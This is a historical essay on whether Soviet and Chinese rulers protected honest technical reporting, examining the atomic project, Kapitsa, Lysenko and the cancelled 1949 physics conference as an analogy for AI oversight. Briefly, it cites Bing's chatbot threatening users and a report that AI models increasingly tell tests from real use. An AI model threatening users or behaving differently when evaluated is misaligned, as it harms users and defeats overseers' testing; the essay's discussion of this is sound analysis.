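# Authoritarian technical projects that protected honest engineering reports, and whether a ruler would do the same for AI

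## The dictator's information problem and the claimed exceptions

Authoritarian rulers depend on subordinates for most of what they know about their own countries, and those subordinates have reason to keep bad news from them. Economists and political scientists consider this a standing weakness of dictatorship. The usual counterexamples are technical projects. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb under Joseph Stalin and put the first satellite and human into orbit under his successor, Nikita Khrushchev. Engineers who only flattered their superiors could hardly have done either. One explanation is that the ruler needed the machines to work and therefore had to let the engineers tell the truth. If that is right, a dictator who came to depend on AI systems might also want to hear that they were acting against his intentions, and protect the people who told him.

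### Why bad news stops on its way up

If an official reports that the harvest in his province has failed, his superior may blame him or take the report as criticism of the policy that caused the failure. A false report does him no harm until someone discovers it. If the neighbouring provinces all claim record crops, even a truthful and fairly good figure makes him look incompetent. His superior faces the same choice when reporting upward and may inflate the number again. The ruler cannot solve this problem by demanding honesty, because frightened officials will insist that their false reports are true.

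The economist Wintrobe described how this problem applies to popular support in *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998). Because a dictator can command applause, he cannot tell whether people admire him or are obeying him. Wintrobe's example is the emperor Nero, who took Greek audiences' enthusiasm for his lyre playing as proof of their good taste. The more people fear the ruler, the less he learns about what they think, and the more reason he has to feel insecure.

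Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) model this in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* A popular ruler always gets public displays of support. An unpopular one gets them with probability q, which rises with repression because more people hide their opinions. If the ruler initially believes he is popular with probability p, he should revise that to p / (p + (1 − p)q) after seeing a cheering crowd. Suppose p is 0.4. In a mild regime where q is 0.1, the cheering raises his estimate to about 0.87. In a harsh regime where q is 0.9, his estimate rises only to about 0.43, so he learns almost nothing.

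In the same model, the dilemma has limits. A mildly repressive ruler does not face it, since the support he sees is probably real and his opponents also believe it is. A very repressive ruler remains ignorant, but he can call out the security forces whether or not there is a threat, and at that level of repression doing so has little downside for him. Force can substitute for knowledge when the danger is an uprising but not when it is a cracked pump in a rocket engine, which is one reason to think technology might be a special case.

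Many writers now use "dictator's dilemma" more widely, for any distortion in what a ruler hears from his own staff. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Putkaradze, 2023) uses the term this way and offers a reason the distortion lasts. Suppose a factory should make 100 tractors a month, makes 80, and reports 95. If the director reports the truth the next month, output appears to fall by 15 even though nothing has changed. He must either invent a reason for the fall or admit that he lied, and both are dangerous, so he keeps reporting 95.

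Putkaradze models how concealment affects a ruler's control. In his equations, v is the real deviation from the plan and e is the part of it that advisers conceal. The ruler sees and corrects only v − e, so his corrections push v towards e instead of zero. Once v reaches e, he believes that all is well. In the full model, where random shocks keep arriving and the lies never shrink, control works for some months to a year and then decays over many years. Much of that result comes from the assumption about lies. Putkaradze relaxes it for cases where deviations are small enough for an adviser to hide the correction of a lie among ordinary fluctuations, and the system is then more stable.

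China's Great Leap Forward, the campaign of forced industrialisation and collective farming that Mao Zedong launched in 1958, is the best-known case of false reporting on a national scale. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) traces the grain figures. After Mao criticised cautious colleagues and promoted enthusiasts, local officials began competing to report the highest yields. The record claim for rice rose from about 24 tonnes per hectare in July 1958 to about 450 in September. All 22 provinces in the data overstated their 1958 output to Beijing, Jilin by 13 per cent and Shandong by 308 per cent. The leaders knew the reports were somewhat exaggerated. In November the vice-premier for agriculture gave Mao an estimate of 425 million tonnes that allowed for this, with 375 million guaranteed in the worst case, but the actual harvest was about 200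 million.

The central government had no other way of finding out. It had closed the private grain markets, so prices could not rise to signal a shortage. The press reported miraculous results, and local officials staged the inspection tours. The director of the national statistics bureau advised his provincial directors to report whatever pleased their local leaders and to keep the real figures in case the central government asked for them. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the false reporting in the summer of 1959, Mao purged him. China exported a net 4.16 million tonnes of grain that year. Deaths from the famine peaked in 1960, at about ten million, and systematic relief began only in 1961.

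Fan and colleagues dispute the view of some historians that Mao knew about the deaths and accepted them. They compare how each level of government distributed grain. In 1959 the provinces were already selling more grain back to peasants where the famine was worse, but the central government's transfers did not follow the famine's severity until 1961. This evidence is indirect, because a central government that knew and did not care might have moved grain in the same way. The central government also cut the area sown with grain by about a tenth in 1959, which is harder to explain if it knew, because the cut makes sense only if it believed there was a surplus.

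### The Soviet bomb and the Soviet rockets

Stalin signed the first directive on a uranium bomb in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov soon became the project's scientific head. The project stayed small until the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. On 20 August the State Defense Committee (1945), the wartime body through which Stalin governed, created a nine-member Special Committee to run it. Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled the secret police, chaired the committee, and Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa were its two scientists. Stalin told Kurchatov to "ask for whatever you like," according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), which summarizes the historian David Holloway's book on the project. Yulii Khariton led the weapons laboratory from 1946. By 1951 the project employed over 600,000 people, most of them in mining and construction, Holloway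 says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Kurchatov's first target date was 1947, but the first test took place on 29 August 1949. The device closely followed the American plutonium bomb, whose design the spy Klaus Fuchs had passed to Moscow. The project tested a first hydrogen device in August 1953 and a more powerful two-stage design in November 1955.

The Soviet rocket programme began with what Soviet teams found in Germany after the war, above all the V-2 missile. Its leading figure was the engineer Sergei Korolev. The secret police had arrested him in 1938, and he had spent six years in prisons, a labour camp and prison design bureaus. In 1946 he became chief designer of long-range missiles. His R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, made its first successful long-range flight in August 1957. Versions of it launched the satellite Sputnik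 on 4 October 1957 and carried Yuri Gagarin into orbit on 12 April 1961. The state kept Korolev's name secret until he died in January 1966.

Some evidence supports treating these programmes as exceptions. Carnegie Quarterly's summary describes the people on the bomb project as coming through the period "relatively unscathed". *Stalin's scientists* (Siddiqi, 2014), a historian's review of a set of biographies by the chemist Istvan Hargittai, agrees that bomb work often insulated leading physicists from persecution. Siddiqi also notes that Soviet managers would set aside deep prejudices for projects that mattered to security. For example, the spacecraft designer Boris Chertok, who was Jewish, kept a high position through years of official antisemitism. But Hargittai found no branch of science in which scientists were immune, and his subjects were an elite. Siddiqi points out that the many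 thousands below them will have lived differently. Those lower-ranking workers were often the ones who knew about faults such as a bad weld or a faulty valve.

### The argument from need

An honest engineering report here means a statement by the people who build or test a system of what they believe about its faults, readiness and risks, passed up unaltered. The argument from need is that a ruler who needs a technology to work will protect the people who make such reports. Applied to AI, the argument concerns reports of misalignment, which is an AI system's tendency to act against the intentions of those who develop or direct it. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, although Microsoft had wanted a helpful search assistant. The threats were fluent and fitted the conversation, so the problem was how the chatbot used its ability, not a lack of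 ability.

In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The ruler needs the technology to work. What counts is what he believes he needs, and that can change quickly. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov were asking for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, and three months later the bomb was the state's first priority. "When need did not protect" examines rulers who had a strong need, or ought to have seen one, and punished or ignored their experts anyway.

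2. If reports about the technology are false, it fails where the ruler can see it. Being physical is not enough for this, since an empty granary is as physical as a bomb that does not explode. The bomb had a test with a date and a place, and Beria was in the command bunker to watch. "Warnings about deadlines and hidden faults" looks at spacecraft and reactors that could work normally for a long time with a serious defect inside them.

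3. The ruler therefore protects the people who report honestly. This does not follow strictly from the first two steps, because he might try to get the truth by threats, spies or rival teams. "Protection from ideology" and "Protection from punishment" examine what Stalin and Beria granted the physicists, and "How rulers checked reports they did not trust" examines the other methods.

4. AI is a technology of this kind. A misaligned system would then have to fail visibly, as a dud bomb does. There is already some reason for doubt: Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. "Does misalignment show itself as a malfunction?" takes up this step.

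5. So a ruler who needs AI will protect those who report that his systems are misaligned. This is the conclusion, and "Would a ruler who needs AI tolerate reports of misalignment?" weighs it against the reasons he might have for silencing them.

### What "protecting honest reports" can mean

"Protects" in the third step covers several things a ruler can grant separately, and the Soviet record is much better on some than on others.

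A dictator can let engineers use theories and methods that the official ideology condemns. The standard example is the cancellation of a 1949 conference that was to have attacked parts of modern physics. A physicist with this freedom can use the right equations, but he still does not know what will happen to him if he reports that the reactor will be a year late.

To report a fault honestly, an engineer needs assurance that he will not lose his position, his liberty or his life for it. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation interview, Holloway says he thinks Beria protected his scientists because they were useful, "until they proved they weren't useful". Protection on those terms is given to the person and depends on his continued success. It is weakest when an engineer has to say that his own design does not work, because the admission also gives his superiors a reason to think him less useful.

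Even if engineers are safe, their reports may not reach the ruler intact, because a manager may rewrite the figures before passing them up. Kapitsa bypassed the managers by writing about a hundred letters to Stalin, who apparently read them but replied to only two. In late 1945 Kapitsa wrote that Beria was the wrong man to run the atomic project because he knew no physics, and compared him to a conductor who could wave the baton but could not read the score. In a postscript he asked Stalin to show Beria the letter. Beria stayed in charge, and according to Carnegie Quarterly, Kapitsa was out of the project by the middle of 1946.

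His letter reached the only person who could have acted on it, and nothing changed at the top of the project. The final test is therefore whether leaders act on what is reported, and it matters most to anyone living near the reactor. Leaders may fail to act even when a warning gets through a system as closed as Mao's. Fan and colleagues record that a few local officials reported grain shortages to Beijing in 1959. The central government expressed concern and told them to find solutions themselves. Some months later the same officials reported that the problem was under control, although the famine in their districts had grown worse.

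## Protection from ideology: Soviet physics and the cancelled conference of 1949

Soviet physicists kept using relativity and quantum mechanics through Stalin's last ideological campaigns, while Soviet geneticists lost the right to do genetics. The usual explanation is that Stalin needed an atomic bomb and the bomb depended on modern physics. The main evidence is that officials planned a national conference on the ideological faults of physics for March 1949 and never held it. According to a story physicists have told ever since, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, had it stopped. If the story is true, Stalin protected physics from ideology because he needed a weapon.

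### Genetics in August 1948

Trofim Lysenko was an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family who denied that genes exist. He believed that plants pass on characteristics they acquire from their surroundings, so a breeder could "retrain" them. His first famous technique was vernalization, chilling the seeds of winter crops and sowing them in spring. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how the government adopted it. In 1929 several leading breeders and plant scientists called the technique promising but advised thorough testing first. But the government, facing a farm crisis that its own forced collectivisation had helped to cause, ordered its immediate use in 1931. Lysenko was offering new crop varieties in two or three years, when geneticists were offering them in four to five.

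By 1935 vernalization had proved laborious and sometimes harmful, because fewer of the treated seeds germinated. Lysenko blamed enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin, and in 1938 Lysenko became president of the Academy of Agricultural Sciences. The police arrested the country's leading geneticist, Nikolai Vavilov, in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943.

Another famine after the war killed about two million people. In late 1946 Stalin personally gave Lysenko 200 grams of seed from a branching wheat that earlier breeders had failed to turn into a field crop. Lysenko promised it would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when ordinary wheat yielded 700 to 800. In October 1947 he wrote to Stalin asking for support against the geneticists. Stalin answered within days that the only scientific theory in biology was that of Michurin, the dead plant breeder whose name Lysenko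 had attached to his own ideas.

Lysenko triumphed at a session of his academy held from 31 July to 7 August 1948, before about 700 people. Stalin had reviewed Lysenko's speech beforehand. Only eight of the 56 other speakers defended genetics. In closing, Lysenko announced that the Party's Central Committee had examined and approved his report, and three of the eight recanted immediately. Only Iosif Rapoport among the other five never recanted, and the Party expelled him. Later that month the minister of higher education, Sergei Kaftanov, ordered the dismissal of everyone who had actively opposed Lysenko's biology. Universities dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, 66 of them professors, and several thousand people in all lost their jobs or rank.

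Historians disagree about whether this outcome was inevitable. Kojevnikov, in *President of Stalin's Academy* (1996), thinks that Lysenko had nearly lost by the spring of 1948, when the Party's own supervisor of science joined his critics, and that he saved himself by cleverly appealing to Stalin over the supervisor's head. Borinskaya and colleagues think that he was bound to win, because the Cold War had made anyone with foreign scientific ties suspect and someone had to be blamed for the famine.

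On either view, the case is a problem for the argument from need. The Soviet state needed grain as badly as it needed any weapon, and that need drew its leaders to Lysenko, who promised the most in the shortest time. They had evidence that his methods failed, but he could always blame a poor harvest on drought, bad seed, careless farmers or saboteurs instead of his theory, whereas a bomb designer has fewer excuses when his device fails in front of the chairman of his committee.

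### Why physicists had reason to worry

Marxist philosophers could build a similar case against modern physics from Lenin's *Materialism and Empirio-criticism* (1908–09), which Soviet students studied in their philosophy courses. Lenin defined materialism as the recognition that objects exist outside the mind. He accused some physicists of sliding into idealism, which in his terms reduced objects to combinations of sensations. Quantum mechanics looked vulnerable to the same charge. In the interpretation that Niels Bohr worked out with Werner Heisenberg, whether one can speak of a particle's exact position or its exact momentum depends on the experiment someone sets up. A suspicious reader could conclude that Bohr had made reality depend on the observer. Relativity invited the same suspicion because observers moving at different speeds measure different lengths and times.

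Pechenkin (2025), in *Ideological pressure on science in the Soviet Union*, describes the most persistent of the critics, the Moscow University philosopher Aleksandr Maksimov. In April 1948 Maksimov wrote in a newspaper popular with intellectuals that Bohr's philosophical position was garbage. Pechenkin points out that Maksimov objected to Bohr's interpretation of quantum mechanics but did not want to discard the theory itself. His main target was Einstein's relativity. In opposing it he followed Arkady Timiriazev, a physicist at the same university, who had lectured in 1934 in favour of American experiments that supposedly refuted Einstein.

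The physicists' chief defender in public was Sergei Vavilov, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and brother of the geneticist who had died in prison. Kojevnikov shows that Vavilov defended physics by separating its "special problems", which only physicists could judge, from its philosophical interpretation, on which philosophers and politicians could comment. He used physical arguments to show that relativity and quantum theory were true, and philosophical arguments to show that they confirmed the official philosophy, dialectical materialism. He was careful never to derive one conclusion from the other. He even applied the method to Newton, calling his ideas of space and time philosophically wrong although his physics was plainly still useful.

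This arrangement let a physicist keep his equations if he gave up control of the commentary. Its protection depended on separating the two, and each side in a dispute drew the line to suit itself. For example, the part of relativity that deals with the universe as a whole, which had no use in weapons, came under attack because it allowed that the universe might be finite.

Physicists also had a more ordinary quarrel. The Academy's institutes controlled the journals, the honours and much of the money, and the professors at Moscow University resented it. In 1944 the university's physics department refused to elect Igor Tamm, a leading theorist at Vavilov's institute, to the chair of theoretical physics he had founded. Academicians protested and partly reversed the decision in 1946, but the people they installed lasted less than a year. After Lysenko's victory, the university physicists saw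 a chance to reopen the quarrel in ideological language.

### How the conference took shape

The earliest document Kojevnikov found in the archives is a draft letter of November 1948 to the Central Committee secretary Georgy Malenkov. It carries the names of Kaftanov, the minister who had dismissed the geneticists, and Vavilov. They complained that physicists did too little to criticise idealism in teaching and research, and asked permission to hold a conference. The ministry evidently wrote the first version, which proposed inviting only the heads of university physics departments, and Vavilov added the Academy of Sciences. Lysenko had won partly by holding his session before the Academy could react, and Vavilov did not intend to let the university physicists meet without him.

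Kaftanov's deputy, the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, chaired the organising committee. The first plan was rather harmless. The official topic was the state of Soviet physics and how to improve teaching, and the planners removed a talk by Maksimov on the struggle against idealism. On 31 January 1949 the Central Committee's Secretariat, which handled the Party's daily business, approved the plan and scheduled the conference for 21–26 March.

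The committee was set up in December 1948 and worked for about three months. It held 41 long sessions, and 106 people took part in the 35 open ones. The university's supporters attended at least twice as often as their opponents and spoke at least three times as often. Many of them wanted a conference on the level of Lysenko's session, and according to Pechenkin so did Topchiev. The supporters searched books and lectures for idealist sentences and retold old departmental quarrels as political offences. At the end of January, the campaign against "cosmopolitans", people supposedly disloyal to Soviet culture, most of whom were Jewish, reached its climax with an editorial in *Pravda*. Within days the physicist Nikolai Akulov was using the word "cosmopolitan" in the committee.

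Not everyone under attack could be defended. Akulov claimed that the late Leonid Mandelstam, founder of an important school of physics, had worked for Germany, but a former pupil refuted the claim. Nobody could save Yakov Frenkel, a theorist who had argued openly against dialectical materialism in 1931, because his critics quoted his own words. They also attacked Moisei Markov, who had tried to give Bohr's ideas a materialist reading in a 1948 article. Vavilov had encouraged him to write it after sounding out officials in Agitprop, the Party's propaganda department.

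In February Vavilov submitted his opening speech for the conference. It criticised idealist remarks by Western authors and the philosophical indifference of some Soviet physicists, and it defended Markov. The committee discussed it for two days and found it more narrative than militant. Members wanted harsher criticism of Soviet colleagues, a mention of Lysenko's session and no defence of Markov. Vavilov reluctantly made these changes. By then the committee had told Frenkel and Markov to rewrite their own speeches as confessions of error. Accusations against Tamm and another theorist, Vladimir Fock, had lacked enough support, but the committee advised both men to criticise others more sharply.

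By the middle of March the organisers had booked a hall, printed invitations and allocated 600 places. They had also drafted a resolution that accused Lev Landau, a leading theorist, and Abram Ioffe, the senior figure in Soviet physics, of servility towards the West. It charged Pyotr Kapitsa, who had lost his institute after quarrelling with Beria, with cosmopolitanism, and Frenkel and Markov with spreading idealism. It also proposed new editorial boards for the journals, and more graduate students and research money for the universities.

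In all those sessions, nobody had accused quantum mechanics itself of idealism. Kojevnikov argues from this draft that the conference would have changed who held power in Soviet physics but would not have banned a theory, whereas Lysenko's session had done both in biology.

The organisers sent everything to the Central Committee for final approval. The conference did not open on 21 March as planned. On 2 April Kaftanov proposed 10 May as a new date, this time without Vavilov's signature. The head of Agitprop, Dmitry Shepilov, reported to the Secretariat on 9 April that the preparations were inadequate and recommended postponing the conference, without naming a new date. The Secretariat agreed. A further proposal from Kaftanov on the training of physicists went unanswered until October, when an official filed it with a note that the Secretariat had cancelled the meeting.

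### Did Kurchatov save physics?

Physicists have a simpler account of these weeks. One version comes from Igor Golovin, deputy director of Kurchatov's institute, who told it to the nuclear physicist E. Kruglyakov. Kruglyakov published it in a 2001 book, and Ludwik Kowalski translated the passage for a physics mailing list. In this version, Beria suggested to Kurchatov that "idealistic" physics such as quantum mechanics and relativity should be abandoned. Kurchatov immediately replied that the bomb's design depended on both theories and that the country needed the bomb. Beria told Stalin, and the session was cancelled.

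The passage does not indicate that Golovin was present, and the book appeared more than fifty years after the conversation. The story also varies. In the version Kojevnikov reports from physicists' folklore, Kurchatov goes to Beria, and possibly to Stalin, to warn that the conference would damage work on the bomb. In Golovin's version, Beria raises the subject himself. Two respected historians nevertheless accepted the story: A. S. Sonin, who wrote the fullest Russian history of the campaign against idealism in physics, and David Holloway, in his book on the Soviet bomb. Borinskaya and colleagues also state, in one sentence and without evidence, that only the military importance of nuclear research saved quantum physics and relativity from being condemned.

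Kojevnikov rejects this account for several reasons. No document supports it. In April 1949 Kurchatov had not yet shown that he could build a bomb, so he lacked the standing to overrule an ideological campaign. Even in private political talk, no one was allowed to argue that correct philosophy could harm correct physics. Finally, the Secretariat decided to cancel the conference, and Kojevnikov found no sign that Beria or Stalin took part in the decision.

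These objections vary in strength. The missing document proves little, because Beria could have settled the matter by telephone. Kurchatov's unproven position could also have helped him, because the first test was less than five months away and nobody responsible for it would have wanted his physicists to spend the spring on confessions. In private, Kurchatov could have told Beria that the bomb depended on certain theories, without saying that philosophy was harming physics, and let Beria draw the conclusion himself.

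The dates are stronger evidence against the claim that Stalin cancelled the conference in March. On 2 April Kaftanov, the minister in charge, asked for a new date in May, so he apparently knew of no such decision. Shepilov recommended a delay and gave poor preparation as the reason, and the Secretariat handled the matter as routine business. Stalin's order might have reached Shepilov but not Kaftanov, but this explanation assumes both that there was a secret order and that the stated reason for the delay was a pretence.

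Kojevnikov attributes the cancellation to a quiet intrigue by Vavilov, who withheld his signature from the new request. Vavilov apparently attended the Secretariat's meeting on 9 April, because it was also considering his proposal to make Topchiev, the chairman of the conference committee, a full member of the Academy. Kojevnikov suggests that this promotion could have been part of the bargain. Another historian, V. D. Esakov, proposed a similar trade, in which Topchiev became the Academy's scientific secretary in return for the cancellation. Others have suggested that the authorities worried about secrecy at such a large gathering, or that the Academy's physicists had eventually won the argument inside the committee. The last explanation fits badly with a draft resolution that condemned Landau and Ioffe.

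There is no more direct evidence for the intrigue than for the conversation with Beria. The intrigue would also explain why no new date was set, but not why the conference failed to meet on 21 March. Vavilov's speech was the one major text still unfinished in the middle of March, and he may have been stalling, though Kojevnikov does not claim this. Pechenkin, writing almost thirty years later, still finds no documented explanation of why the conference did not take place.

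### The nuclear shield without the telephone call

The case for linking the bomb to the survival of physics does not depend on any single conversation. Vizgin (1999), in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, treats 1949 as one episode in a conflict that began in the 1920s. Quantum mechanics and relativity underlay nuclear physics and instruments such as particle accelerators. He argues that physicists used this fact in the 1940s and 1950s to hold off their critics and save their science from the fate of biology. On this view, physicists could make the argument to any official, and their protection did not require an order from the top.

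Some of Kojevnikov's own findings support this weaker claim. He reports that the critics in the committee did not attack people who worked on the bomb. Landau is an exception, since he was doing calculations for the project when the committee drafted its charge against him. But Kurchatov and Yulii Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory, do not appear among the accused, and the committee's members would have known why naming them was unwise. Two days after the postponement, Vavilov informed Beria that Andrei Sakharov, a young physicist at his own institute, had proposed an original design for a hydrogen bomb. Vizgin dates this report to 11 April 1949 in *Этос ученого-ядерщика*, an essay on the ethics of Soviet nuclear scientists. No source connects the report to the conference, but it shows what Vavilov, as president of the Academy, had to offer the state that spring.

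When the philosophical attacks continued in the early 1950s, physicists appealed to Beria himself, evidently expecting him to listen. But by then they had built him a working bomb, so their confidence in 1952 is poor evidence of what Kurchatov could have said in the spring of 1949.

The fate of other fields suggests that the bomb was less decisive. Linguistics had an exact counterpart to Lysenko's school, founded by the anti-Western revolutionary Nikolai Marr. Stalin intervened against it in June 1950, and traditional comparative linguistics, the version practised abroad, won, though nobody needed it for a weapon. Chemists faced a campaign against the theory of resonance, which describes some molecules as a blend of several possible structures, but Pechenkin finds that research in chemistry, as in physics, escaped considerable destruction. Genetics fared worst, even though the food supply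 depended on it.

Pollock (2009), in *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again*, offers a reason why sciences unconnected to the bomb might have fared better after 1948. He finds harsh criticism of Lysenko inside the Central Committee during Stalin's last years, and links it to a wider shift in official ideology from *partiinost'*, loyalty to the Party line, towards *nauchnost'*, scientific truthfulness. Pollock quotes the historian Yuri Slezkine, who observed that Stalin remained infallible but now claimed to base his decisions on the disputes of professional scholars. In 1952 a botanical journal could attack Lysenko's theory of species with Stalin's permission. If the leadership was becoming more willing to let experts settle scientific questions, physics would have benefited along with the other sciences. Nikita Khrushchev later went back to stressing Party loyalty, and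 Lysenko kept his hold on agricultural science until Khrushchev fell in 1964.

The bomb's influence is easiest to see in the years after it was tested. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including Landau, Tamm and Khariton, signed a letter asking the Party leadership to end Lysenko's domination of biology. Lysenko lost the presidency of his academy, and in 1956–57 the physics institutes of the Academy of Sciences began to house genetics laboratories. Stalin was dead by then and repression had eased, so the physicists' prestige was not the only cause. Still, they were now able to shelter geneticists, though they had barely been able to protect themselves in 1949.

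The story about Kurchatov and Beria is possible but unproven, and the official papers fit Kojevnikov's account better. A more credible claim is that the bomb protected physicists in a general way, by making some of them too useful to attack and giving all of them a good argument. It was one of several advantages, and Vavilov's skill as a bureaucrat may have mattered as much in April 1949.

### Using a theory and reporting a failure

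Physicists kept the use of certain theories in 1949, but they were less safe themselves. Frenkel and Markov had already had to prepare their confessions when the conference was cancelled. In April the philosophical journal that had published Markov's article printed a set of replies declaring it wrong. The journal's previous editor, Bonifaty Kedrov, had defended Markov but had since lost control of the journal in the campaign against cosmopolitans. In late 1950 Ioffe gave up the directorship of his Leningrad institute, which Kojevnikov connects with the government's antisemitic turn. Pechenkin notes that nobody went to prison over the disputes in quantum physics and that there were no great changes of staff. But physicists had to phrase their results in the language of the official philosophy, and the orthodox among them advanced faster.

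Protection of this kind is also weak evidence that anyone could report bad news, because scientists can use a correct theory without reporting honestly. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a wheat breeder and former student of Nikolai Vavilov, had used genetics to produce a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease. At Lysenko's session, he said that he had worked by Lysenko's principles. He went on using genetics, and the wheat was good, but his report on how he had made it was false. An official who believed him would have credited Lysenko with the result and ordered more of the methods that did not work.

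A bomb physicist had the opposite problem. He could say openly which theory he used. In a plutonium core, some atoms split spontaneously and release neutrons, which can start the chain reaction before the core is fully compressed and so weaken the explosion. Suppose that a few months before the first test he redid the calculations and found this likelier than the designers had assumed. No philosopher would have called his work idealist, but he would still have had to tell his superiors that the device they had promised Beria might fail, and the Secretariat's decisions of 9 April did not make that any safer.

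One piece of testimony comes close to linking the two freedoms. Vizgin's essay on the nuclear scientists quotes Viktor Adamskii, a theorist at Arzamas-16, the closed town where Khariton's laboratory designed the weapons. Adamskii remembered a sort of political club in the theoretical departments, which the security services presumably knew about and tolerated as long as the talk stayed inside. A senior ministry official said he had repeatedly had to explain to the Central Committee's staff that nuclear physicists had to be free to say what they thought, even utter nonsense, or they would lose the ability to think and to sort out scientific questions.

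If Adamskii's memory is right, an official of the time understood the argument from need. He saw that people who must watch every word become worse at physics. But loose talk about politics among a few theorists did the ministry no harm, whereas a report that a weapon would be late or might not work threatened the officials who had to pass it on.

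## Protection from punishment: who was safe in the atomic project

Stalin did receive bad news about the schedule, and the scientists responsible for the delays survived. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation interview, Holloway recalls that Beria had to write to tell Stalin the project would miss Kurchatov's original dates, and that the dates slipped again before the test of August 1949. Holloway says that trouble with plutonium production closed the first reactor for a year and that the enrichment plants delivered no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Kurchatov and Khariton kept their posts throughout.

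The delays are good but limited evidence for the argument from need. Nobody could have hidden from Stalin that 1947 had passed without an explosion, and he heard it from Beria, not an engineer. Others who displeased the leadership during the same years lost their posts, their freedom or their lives. They include Kapitsa, one of the two scientists on the Special Committee, and geologists looking for the project's uranium.

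### Kapitsa against Beria

Kapitsa had very high standing when he joined the committee in August 1945. He had won two Stalin Prizes, and that spring the state had made him a Hero of Socialist Labour, its highest civilian honour. He also ran a government department that produced oxygen for industry using a turbine machine he had invented.

Kapitsa's quarrel with Beria began over oxygen. Kozhevnikov (1991) reconstructs it from Kapitsa's papers in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*. (He is the same historian as Kojevnikov, who later studied the cancelled physics conference.) When Kapitsa's department was about to absorb a rival one, the rival department's head, M. K. Sukov, wrote to Stalin that Kapitsa behaved like a monopolist and cared more about his inventions than about production. Beria quoted the letter at a government meeting and proposed making Sukov Kapitsa's deputy.

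Kapitsa wrote to Stalin on 3 October, asking to leave the atomic project. He argued that scientists would one day need the rank that patriarchs had once held beside emperors, and that it was time for men like Beria to learn some respect for them. Stalin did not answer. On 25 November Kapitsa wrote a longer letter, which compared Beria to a conductor who could not read the score. He complained that the project was copying the Americans instead of looking for a cheaper and quicker route, and that it was spreading its effort over too many methods. He wanted a single plan with one person in command. He also wrote that leaders should be chosen for what they had already achieved, a standard that critics at the time often said Kurchatov did not meet, and that no administrator's order should be valid without a scientist's signature.

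Kozhevnikov reads this as a bid for power. Kapitsa wrote that he felt responsible for the whole project but had no power to do things his way. His threat to resign may have been rhetorical, but Stalin took it literally and released him from the committee in December.

Most of what Kapitsa wrote in these letters was about who should give orders, which was a more dangerous subject for Beria than a technical fault. Very little of it was technical reporting, and he had not found a fault in a reactor or an error in a calculation. His one large technical claim, that a cheaper route existed, was a judgement about strategy. Nobody tried that route, so nobody knows whether he was right, but the copied American design did work at its first test.

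The events of 1946 are more relevant to engineering reports. On 4 April, Stalin sent Kapitsa a short, friendly note saying he found the letters instructive and was thinking of meeting him. According to Holloway's 1990 essay in The New York Review of Books, the prospect alarmed Beria, who asked permission to arrest Kapitsa. Stalin replied, "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him."

The evidence for this reply is third-hand. A general, Khrulev, told Kapitsa that he had been in the room, and Kapitsa's assistant Pavel Rubinin recounted this in an interview, Russian Peace and Democracy's *Pavel Rubinin (Peter Kapitza's assistant), 1992* (1992). According to Rubinin, Stalin's reason was that Kapitsa was too famous in the West. Holloway suggests that Stalin may also have wanted to show Beria who was in charge. Neither reason concerns the need for a bomb, and Kapitsa had already left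 the project, so his survival does not support the argument from need.

Beria then used a technical review to remove Kapitsa. A state commission had just examined Kapitsa's newest oxygen machine and found only slight defects. In May the government told the commission to investigate all of his department's work on his invention, and added two ministers and three engineers whom Kapitsa regarded as his opponents. A month later the enlarged commission reported that German machines were much more economical. It had not invited him to its meetings or told him the case against him. The metallurgist Ivan Bardin wrote a separate opinion opposing his removal, but it had no effect. On 17 August 1946 Stalin signed the decree that dismissed Kapitsa from his institute, and Sukov took over the oxygen department. Among other things, the decree accused Kapitsa of ignoring foreign innovations, nine months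 after he had complained that the bomb project was copying them.

Kozhevnikov thinks Beria probably arranged Kapitsa's departure from the atomic project in December 1945, but knows of no document that proves it. Holloway holds Beria responsible for the oxygen inquiry, presumably with Stalin's agreement. Some of the commission's criticism may have been fair, but its verdict changed in under two months, after hostile members joined, and the government formally withdrew the report in 1958. While Beria needed truthful figures from his physicists, his government was producing an untrustworthy engineering report about another industry.

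Kapitsa lost his posts but not his liberty. He did small experiments at his country house. Rubinin says he feared that the police would kill him there in a staged accident, as they had killed the actor Solomon Mikhoels in 1948. He lost his last university post in January 1950, after missing the celebrations of Stalin's seventieth birthday. That year Malenkov told him that Stalin was still reading his letters, including those addressed to Malenkov. Stalin apparently valued Kapitsa's frank letters, although he never met him or restored him to his posts. Kapitsa got his institute back only in 1955, after Stalin and Beria had both died.

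An engineer could learn from this to report a fault without blaming the boss. But sometimes the boss is the cause. If welders at a reactor were skipping inspections because Beria's deadline left no time for them, an engineer could not explain the bad welds properly without criticising the deadline. Rubinin remembers that people who worked with Kapitsa were terrified by his letters, and that his secretary begged him not to send the one about Beria. They probably didn't try anything similar.

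### The geologists who did not find enough uranium

In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get uranium for a bomb. Most of the early supply came from mines in Eastern Europe. At home, the government sent out 270 field parties in 1946, ordered geologists to test old museum samples for radioactivity, and asked schoolchildren and hunters to look for ore. The Council of Ministers judged the results of 1946 and 1947 unsatisfactory.

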